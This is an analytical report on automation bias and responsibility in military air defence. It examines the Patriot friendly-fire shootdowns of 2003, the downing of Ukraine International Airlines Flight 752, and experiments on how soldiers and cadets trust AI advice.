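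*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the second crew saw. Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, relied partly on unnamed sources for this account. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The published accounts describe the time available as seconds but give no exact figure.

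According to Hawley, the launch came so quickly because the batteries were still in automatic mode when the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare, but the first launcher to become ready fired, and White was killed. Commanders had added this step so that a person could reconsider before firing, but the director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure. According to Central Command's simpler summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

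The sources also disagree about what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 when it searched for a target. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a mechanism that could partly reconcile the two accounts. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. A full reconstruction is unlikely because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

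If the radars were interfering with one another, their matching reports came from a shared fault. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a second Patriot report added far less evidence than a report from a different kind of sensor would have. The Patriot operators treated the second report as independent evidence.

A battery in Jordan had seen the false tracks before the invasion, but an internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's team was in a Patriot operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told the team they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

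### Formal control without the means to use it

American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined it. The Army could claim to meet the requirement by having someone sit at the control station. He argues that an automated weapon is in effect fully automatic if its crew is inadequately trained. Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person assigned to supervise AI may not understand it well enough, or be fast enough, to intervene.

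The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide and almost no outside information. The crew that fired on the F/A-18 had speed data available but no time to look at it. Ding therefore doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially.

Two incidents in Riggs's report suggest that crews could sometimes overrule the software. On the night White died, the system at another battery about 100 miles to the south reclassified the second F/A-18 in his flight from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they were further back and so had more time to examine the flight data, and they did not fire. The next day, the system at the battery that had appeared to be under attack showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its commanders held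 back because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The commanders' distrust came only after White's death, and holding fire would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

Operators who mostly watch a machine get less practice at doing the work themselves. Hawley writes that when something unusual happens, they notice it later and take longer to regain control. The general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Consistently accurate automation can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people made more automation-bias errors with it than with automation of varying accuracy.

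Hawley bases his argument about declining skill on research into automation, including the experience of airline pilots, and on his own observation of Patriot crews. He reports no test of the same crews before and after long periods of automatic operation. Some operators may never have acquired the skill. After 1991 the Army assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and shortened their training, which then consisted largely of rote drills. Trainers would also have struggled to prepare anyone for the false tracks of 2003, because Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not get the system to reproduce them.

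Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon settled the requirements early and left most testing by soldiers until the end, when changes were expensive. Tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the problem and the Army did not include it in operator training. By this account, better training could have helped, but only if it had covered the problem found in those tests.

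The official response to the F/A-18 case focused on the final minutes. An Army board thought the tactical director could have aborted the interceptors in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand was probably never issued.

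### Nine missiles stopped, two aircraft lost

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. According to a Central Command spokesperson in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land.

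| What was there | Crews fired | Crews did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| An Iraqi ballistic missile | 9 engaged: 8 successes and 1 probable success | Misses: none that threatened a defended area; at least 6 others left alone |
| A friendly aircraft or no missile at all | False alarms acted on: 2 aircraft shot down, 3 people killed | Almost all of the 41,000 sorties, and hundreds of false tracks according to Riggs |

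The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the 11 occasions on which Patriot crews fired, or 18 percent. The rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with about 60 batteries watching those flights, possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very rare fault could kill someone. The largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war almost everything in the sky was friendly.

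The case for firing quickly is that a missile that gets through can kill many people. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. If a missile that gets through kills 28 people and a mistaken shot kills two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 2 in 30, or about 7 percent. This assumes that the interceptor always works and that every missile would be as deadly as that Scud. In 2003 commanders also feared chemical warheads, which would lower the threshold.

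The same reasoning does much less to justify the shot at the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile threatens a radar and the few people near it, and the one that the F-16 fired at a Patriot battery killed nobody. Waiting is still risky, because losing a radar could expose the troops it protects to later missiles. But that danger differs from letting a ballistic missile hit a barracks, so the same default may not suit both threats.

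Ding attributes the 1991 failure to a timing error in the software, which lost precision when the computer ran for long periods, so this failure is also a poor example of people being too slow. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it, another case of designers misjudging how soldiers would use the system.

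The 2003 war did not show whether slower human decisions would have let missiles through. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow, but their short range still left crews little time. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the order let none through. Hawley accepts that a large salvo would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking every track, and he supports a high level of automation for that case. He criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

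### Changes since 2003

Some remedies dealt with the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out recommendations to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. These would have helped with the IFF fault on the Tornado that was shot down, but not with false missile tracks.

According to Ding, the US military updated Patriot's software and changed its displays. Hawley considers the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, and instructors began teaching trainees to question the software's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. As of 2017, however, training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar incidents still occurred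 in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

The Defense Science Board had also called for better links between Patriot and other air defences, but Behrens, a career Army air defence officer, writes that the American services struggle to make their systems and procedures work together.

There is little public evidence on how Patriot crews divided the work with automation in 2025 and 2026. Recent shootdowns show that forces still misidentify friendly aircraft, but they do not show what part automation played. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, which The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes to many problems, some systemic. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American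 aircraft brought down a US F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026.

The incident most like those of 2003 happened in Kuwait in March 2026, during Iranian missile and drone attacks. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that people generally believe a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but that anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Until investigators publish the cause, the incident cannot count as evidence about Patriot's software or its crews.

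## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and who was held responsible

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Like the Patriot crews in 2003, the Iranians were looking for missiles among many harmless aircraft. Their launcher was misaligned by more than 100 degrees, so a flight from Tehran's own airport appeared to be coming from Iraq. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI was involved, but data that could have exposed the error already existed. Iran, the victims' families and four foreign governments still disagree about who is responsible.

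### From the alert to the launch

At about 2 a.m. Tehran time, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces. It was retaliating for the US drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. The fullest account of what followed is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). A team of Canadian officials wrote it using classified intelligence, videos and Iran's own reports.

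Iran expected the United States to strike back and positioned mobile missile units around Tehran. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), later said that the air defence network had warned its units of incoming cruise missiles several times. No American counterstrike came, so those warnings were false alarms. They would have made any crew more likely to mistake an unfamiliar track for a missile.

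The crew that fired was operating an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. The system must be aligned with north to show targets in the right direction. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) attributes a 107-degree misalignment to human error after the unit moved. Iran's final report, in March 2021, gives the misalignment as 105 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees. An error of 107 degrees made it appear at 250 degrees, roughly in the direction of Iraq, and seem to be flying towards Tehran.

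| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The missile unit arrives west of Tehran |
| About 04:00 | The military takes over approval of civilian departures |
| 04:54 | According to Iran, the unit moves 100 metres and loses its alignment |
| 05:54 to 05:55 | The request to start Flight 752's engines reaches the military, and the flight gets clearance |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
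| 06:14:19 | According to Iran, the operator reports the target, but the message does not reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after the failed message. Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, which may refer only to the last part of that interval. Iranian procedure prohibited operators from firing if they could not reach the coordination centre. Iran's investigators describe a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the failed message, the misidentification and the launch without permission. They argue that the aircraft would have survived if any one of these errors had not occurred.

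### What Iran and Canada dispute

Canada and Iran agree on more than their public statements suggest. The Canadian team found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack, and thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat. It also knew of no evidence against Iran's claim that he fired without permission. The two governments disagree mainly about the hours before the launch and the role of his superiors.

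| Issue | Iran's investigators | Canada's forensic team |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the misalignment | The 100-metre move at 04:54 | A misalignment is likely, but so short a move does not normally require realignment |
| Whether the unit was watching | On standby until 06:07 | Probably operating for about six hours, given the high alert |
| The failed message | The operator tried to report the target | Unconfirmed; an overloaded network is plausible, but there is no evidence of jamming |
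| Role of the military command | Outside the scope of an air accident investigation | Command very likely missed many chances to notice the misalignment |
| Risk to flights leaving Tehran | Low, and correctly assessed | Severely underestimated |

How much blame the operator's immediate superiors deserve depends largely on whether the unit was on standby until 06:07. Nine flights left the airport before Flight 752 that morning, four of them after the supposed move. If the unit was watching, each of those four would have appeared in the wrong place. Under Iran's stated procedure, the operator would have asked his command about them, and someone should have noticed the error. If the unit was on standby, no other flight departed while it was watching, and its command had far less chance to notice. The earlier flights' safe departure fits either version. Canada's team thinks its own version is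 much more likely, but it inferred the exchanges with command from Iranian procedure, and outsiders cannot check the classified material it consulted.

Speaking for Canada's Transportation Safety Board in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called Iran's explanation plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. They also rejected Iran's exclusion of military activities from the report, which left out the operator's training, the calibration procedure and the reasons why communication failed. Ukraine dismissed the final report as "a cynical attempt to hide" the true causes, according to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021).

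### What fused data could have changed

The misalignment changed the direction in which the aircraft appeared, but not its speed, distance or altitude. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the error should not have affected whether the operator could see that the target was climbing. Flight 752 was climbing like an ordinary airliner, but it is not known how clearly this launcher displayed altitude.

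Software could have found the misalignment using only geometry, without machine learning, by comparing the launcher's tracks with those from civil radar. A constant alignment error rotates every object on the display by the same angle. With only one aircraft, some rotation will always make the two bearings match, so the match could be a coincidence. If the same rotation also lines up two or three more aircraft, with matching distances and speeds, a misaligned launcher is by far the most likely explanation. The program could then warn the crew or correct the display.

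The timing of such a check matters as much as its accuracy. If the launcher was monitoring air traffic for six hours, the 21 arrivals and nine departures gave many chances to find the error before anyone had to decide whether to fire. In Iran's account, there were only a few minutes and perhaps one or two aircraft within radar range. Even then, a launcher that could not enter operating mode until it had confirmed its alignment would have caught the fault.

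Simply overlaying civil flights on the operator's screen might have made things worse. If an aircraft is 10 kilometres away, a 105-degree error places it almost 16 kilometres from its true position. A program that matched tracks by position alone would have treated the airliner and the operator's target as two objects. The screen would then have shown a civil flight in the south-east and an unidentified intruder in the south-west, which would have seemed to confirm the threat. Combining sensor data helps only if the program first tests each sensor for errors.

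Fused data also has to reach the launcher. The military had handled Flight 752's clearance about 20 minutes before the launch, and its coordination centre had access to civil radar data. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the crew received any of this information. If the network was too overloaded to carry the operator's message, it might not have carried flight tracks either.

A receiver on the vehicle could have avoided that problem, because airliners broadcast their identity and position by radio. Flightradar24's *Ukrainian flight PS752 crashes shortly after take off from Tehran* offers the recorded broadcasts from Flight 752 for download, and Iran's investigators confirmed that the signals were normal when the first missile was fired. A broadcast that matched the target's distance, speed and climb would have been a strong reason to wait, though not proof that the aircraft was harmless,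 because an attacker could imitate one. The SA-15's own identification equipment might not have helped, because Russian systems often query aircraft on a different frequency band from the one airliners use.

### Decisions that better data would not have changed

Before the operator saw anything, senior officials had created the danger by stationing missile units on high alert near an international airport while keeping the airspace above Tehran open. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying a civil aircraft as very high along the Iraqi border, high on four western air routes and low for departures from Tehran. It cleared traffic from the western routes, but its only precaution for flights leaving Tehran was to require military approval before departure.

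Iran did not warn airlines until after the crash. The US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 3:40 a.m., citing the risk of misidentification, but its notice did not go to Ukraine. Eight other flights left Tehran between the missile attack on Iraq and the departure of Flight 752.

A risk model could have challenged the "low" rating, but the officials already knew where the launchers were, how tense the crews were and that the airport was open. After the crash, the military repeated its assessment with the errors included and again concluded that the flight had been safe to depart. Since the military did not revise its estimate after 176 deaths, it probably would not have done so because of a computer's warning. Fox and Van Themsche quote a Dutch finding, made after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, that states at war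 do not restrict their airspace on their own initiative.

### The Iranian trial and the international claims

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then attributed the disaster to human error. Prosecutors indicted ten people without publishing their names or what each had allegedly done. In April 2023, an Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. The association of victims' families rejected the court as illegitimate and wants the senior officials who kept the airspace open to face trial. In its own investigation, published by PS752 Justice (2023), the association also accuses Iran's accident investigators of breaching international rules.

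Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have pursued Iran as a state, so they do not have to identify a guilty individual. In July 2023 they brought a claim for reparations before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. Six months later they filed a complaint with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. TRT World's *Countries file UN complaint over 2020 flight downed by Iran* (2024) quotes their accusation that Iran used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight.

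Much of the argument since then has been about who may hear the case. ICAO's governing council confirmed its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ. The appeal concerns jurisdiction, not whether Iran broke the law. In the latest reported step, the four states filed their joint reply on 27 March 2026, according to Fakty's *Сбитие самолета МАУ* (2026).

In 2024 an Ontario court held that Ukraine International Airlines had failed to prove it was not negligent in letting the flight depart, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. The airline may therefore owe families more than the basic compensation set by treaty. Canada's forensic team, however, had found that the airline knew little about the military danger.

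### Command responsibility

In international criminal law, command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies it to military commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Iran has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

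The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to Flight 752 because it requires an underlying crime by a subordinate. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but if the operator sincerely believed he was firing at a cruise missile, he did not intend to attack civilians, and his commanders cannot be liable under the doctrine for a crime he did not commit. They could still be responsible for their own negligence in deploying a badly supervised crew beside a working airport. Much of the public demand to hold commanders responsible is about this broader kind of responsibility.

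The doctrine would fit even less well if an AI system had recommended firing. Software cannot commit crimes, so a commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent them. However, it might be easier to prove that the commander was negligent, because developers can measure before deployment how often a classifier mistakes airliners for missiles. A commander who received those results and placed the system near an airport could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

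### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure in a complex system despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed or managed it.

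Iran's official account partly fits this pattern. Its final report concentrates on the operator and treats the wider military as out of scope, and in his preface to the Canadian report, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called the junior personnel scapegoats. But if Iran's account is correct, the operator himself chose to fire, breaking a rule designed for exactly this situation, and fired again 30 seconds later. The Canadian team also had unconfirmed information that he might have trained others on the SA-15. He may deserve serious blame even if his superiors are using him to avoid theirs.

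An AI recommendation would reduce the operator's real control, but not necessarily the blame he could face. If the screen had shown "cruise missile, 95 percent" and he had fired, investigators could have blamed him for trusting the software without checking. If he had held back and a real missile had struck, they could have blamed him for ignoring the software. A fair judgement would depend on what the screen had shown him, what he had learned in training about the system's errors, and whether he could have checked the recommendation in 43 seconds.

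### Whether AI leaves nobody to blame

A "responsibility gap" exists when something causes serious harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument is that people are to blame only for what they could control and foresee. If a system learns its behaviour from data, neither its developers nor its users may be able to predict a particular error. The machine cannot be blamed either, since it is not a moral agent, so perhaps nobody is responsible.

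Developers can foresee that a classifier will sometimes misclassify aircraft, even if nobody could predict that it would mistake this Boeing for a missile at 06:14. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system can be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to dangerous outcomes. In the Tehran case, commanders could foresee misidentification even without AI, and had formally assessed the risk.

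This reply does not close every gap. Even if developers test the software thoroughly, commanders close the airspace whenever they reasonably can, and a trained operator follows the rules, a rare combination of signals might still cause a fatal error. Such blameless accidents already happen with ordinary equipment, but they could become more common with learning systems, whose failures are harder to anticipate. A developer who accepted a small, known error rate may be partly at fault, but blaming that person for 176 deaths as if they had fired the missile seems disproportionate.

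For Flight 752, an AI system would mostly have made responsibility harder to trace. The people who chose the alert level, positioned the launcher and kept the airport open would have made the same choices. Investigators would also have had to examine the people who selected the training data, approved the software and set its threshold for recommending a launch, and everyone involved could more plausibly have blamed someone else. Even without an AI system, Iran has kept the chain of responsibility obscure by withholding the evidence.

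### Records an inquiry would need

To divide blame after an AI-assisted launch, investigators would have to reconstruct what the system did and what the operator could have done about it.

| Record | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data and alignment settings | Whether the software received wrong data or misread correct data |
| Model version, settings and later updates | Whether the system in use was the one that developers had tested and commanders had approved |
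| Test results and known faults | What developers and commanders should have foreseen |
| The exact advice shown, with its stated confidence | Whether the operator saw a warning, a recommendation or an apparently settled fact |
| Times of detection, advice, operator actions and launch | Whether the operator had a real chance to check or refuse |
| Messages to and from command | Whether anyone else knew about the error or authorised the launch |

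The model version is easy to overlook. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. If a system can rewrite its own program during operation, investigators may be unable to tell what code was running. A military would need to preserve a copy of the exact model with its inputs, so that investigators could rerun the case and see whether changing one input, such as the launcher's alignment, changed the recommendation. Even a perfect replay would not show why the operator believed the advice, so investigators would still need testimony.

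Records are also of little use if the government under suspicion controls them. Iran has not given outsiders access to the launcher's recorders. Workers bulldozed the crash site within hours, and Iran did not allow Canada's experts to listen to the cockpit recordings. Under Annex 13, the international rules for investigating air accidents, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, even if its own forces shot the aircraft down. In 2026, after six and a half years of campaigning, the families' association announced that states would amend those rules, according to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانواده‌های جان‌باختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بین‌المللی انجامید*.

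### The strike on a school in Minab

A US strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, raises similar questions. It killed about 120 children during the war that began on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Maven, an AI system from Palantir that helps analysts find and select targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports, based on accounts from American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

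Who was responsible depends on which of these explanations is correct. If analysts failed to update an old entry for the site, the main failure might have been theirs, and the software could have processed the entry correctly. If someone warned that the building was a school, investigators would need to know who received the warning and whether the pace of the campaign left time to act on it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the public cannot yet tell how much the AI contributed.

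## The West Point experiment on trusting AI advice

Experiments can measure how often trained people follow a machine's wrong advice or ignore its right advice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can give it to many people. An inquiry into a shootdown cannot, because it examines only one disaster. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. But all the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Patriot crews in 2003 could not do this, because the software had already labelled the track as a missile when it appeared on their screens.

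### Ten aircraft and an adviser

The cadets took the survey in May 2025, after their teachers emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course marks. The 236 who completed it took a median of 12 minutes. The researchers took the public's answers from a 2022 survey in nine countries, using only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

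Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback on whether each answer was right. They then completed ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers had written the messages in advance and chose at random whether each one was right. No chatbot or other working AI was involved, although Defense One (2026) described the resulting errors as trusting a mistaken chatbot.

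| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Counted trials (easier rounds with AI advice) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
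| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched for an AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched for a human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

### Reading the percentages

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this error. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of roughly 258 trials, or 8 percent, and the public in 143 of roughly 796, or 18 percent. These figures are close to the regression's predictions, which used only the 870 trials with wrong advice and complete data. The higher rates matter more to a commander who wants to know what will happen when the software makes a mistake.

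The figure of about 45 percent for right advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues label it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But if half the advice was right, 229 refusals in roughly 258 trials would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when the adviser agreed with it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after receiving the same advice from the AI would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about automation bias but not about algorithm aversion.

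The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. They switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the difference between AI and human advisers was too small to be statistically significant. Neither description made a significant difference to the public. (The summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, about twice those in the text, and the researchers do not explain why. The gap between the groups is similar either way.)

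Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It shows that cadets take claims about testing seriously, which is sensible if the claims are true. In the experiment, however, the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Both were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants couldn't know this because they got feedback only in practice. A manufacturer's exaggerated claim about testing might sway the same cadets just as easily.

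### Why the cadets did better

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest that this education, together with military training, may have protected them from following wrong advice. They did not test that explanation, and some of their results count against it. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, but in a regression that controlled for group, participants with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

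Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public got 52 percent right in practice, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, while most cadets could tell the aircraft apart. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The cadets' advantage persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are too few to measure a person's skill precisely, so the control may have removed only part of the difference in skill.

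The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that most people still know little about AI. They also accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure since 2022. The groups differed in nationality too, because the cadets were at an American academy and the public came from nine countries. The regression did not control for country. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to AI training before the experiment and the rest to training afterwards.

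The idea that knowing a little about AI might be riskier than knowing nothing came from the original survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, analysed responses from all 9,000 adults who took part in 2022. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The results at the high-knowledge end of the curve are also based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

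In that survey too, people who got every practice round right later changed their answers on an AI adviser's advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. This supports the view that skill at the task, as well as knowledge of AI, helps people resist advice.

### From aircraft pictures to a missile warning

In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, and participants could not be certain whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left these rounds out when they counted errors, since it is difficult to call someone biased for trusting advice they cannot check. But officers assessing a missile launch often cannot check the advice either. In the full 2022 survey, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, so the error rates from the easier rounds may underestimate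 those in a warning centre.

Friendly and enemy aircraft were both common in the experiment, but an officer watching for nuclear attack who had reported "no attack" every day since 1945 would have been right every time. Such an officer might come to dismiss any alarm, or might trust software that had also been right every day, and the experiment cannot show which. Even a low rate of following wrong advice can do harm when there are many harmless objects. If software had mistaken 1 in 1,000 of the 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003 for missiles, and crews had followed it at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, they would have fired on three or four friendly aircraft, or seven or eight at the public's rate.

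The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias. It could not test whether people fail to act because the software gives no advice, since participants had no second decision to make in the rounds without advice. No lives were at stake, and participants decided alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that an officer ordered to act on the software's classification may follow wrong advice without being biased.

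The evidence on senior officers is about their attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most aged between 36 and 55. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI-enabled weapons or systems whose features, such as accuracy, autonomy and expected civilian deaths, varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. It fell to 0.47 when expected civilian deaths were highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

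These officers clearly would not trust just any AI system. However, they were rating descriptions without time pressure, and people who say they distrust a system may still follow it when rushed. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. That threshold is a weak guarantee in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare.

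### Soldiers who ignored the machine

Experiments in two other militaries found little sign of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a realistic copy of an AI system for choosing targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

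Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 Australian cadets and trainee officers. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might be holding a rifle, a phone or a camera. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, apparently because the participants trusted what they could see for themselves.

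These results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will simply obey a machine, but they do not carry over easily to missile warning. An officer at a warning centre cannot check the missile by eye, as the Australians could check the person's hands. The Israelis were deciding whether to start an attack, whereas an officer who believes that missiles are already on their way faces the opposite pressure, because doing nothing may lead to deaths. People may be cautious about AI advice to attack and much less cautious about an AI warning that they are under attack.

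### What time pressure changes

The West Point time limit applied to the first identification, and the researchers describe no limit on the final answer. Other experiments put people under time pressure while they were using the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In the larger experiment, with 316 participants, those under time pressure relied too much on the AI when its recommendation came before their own answer, though they were also faster than with the alternatives. Participants without time pressure did not show this pattern.

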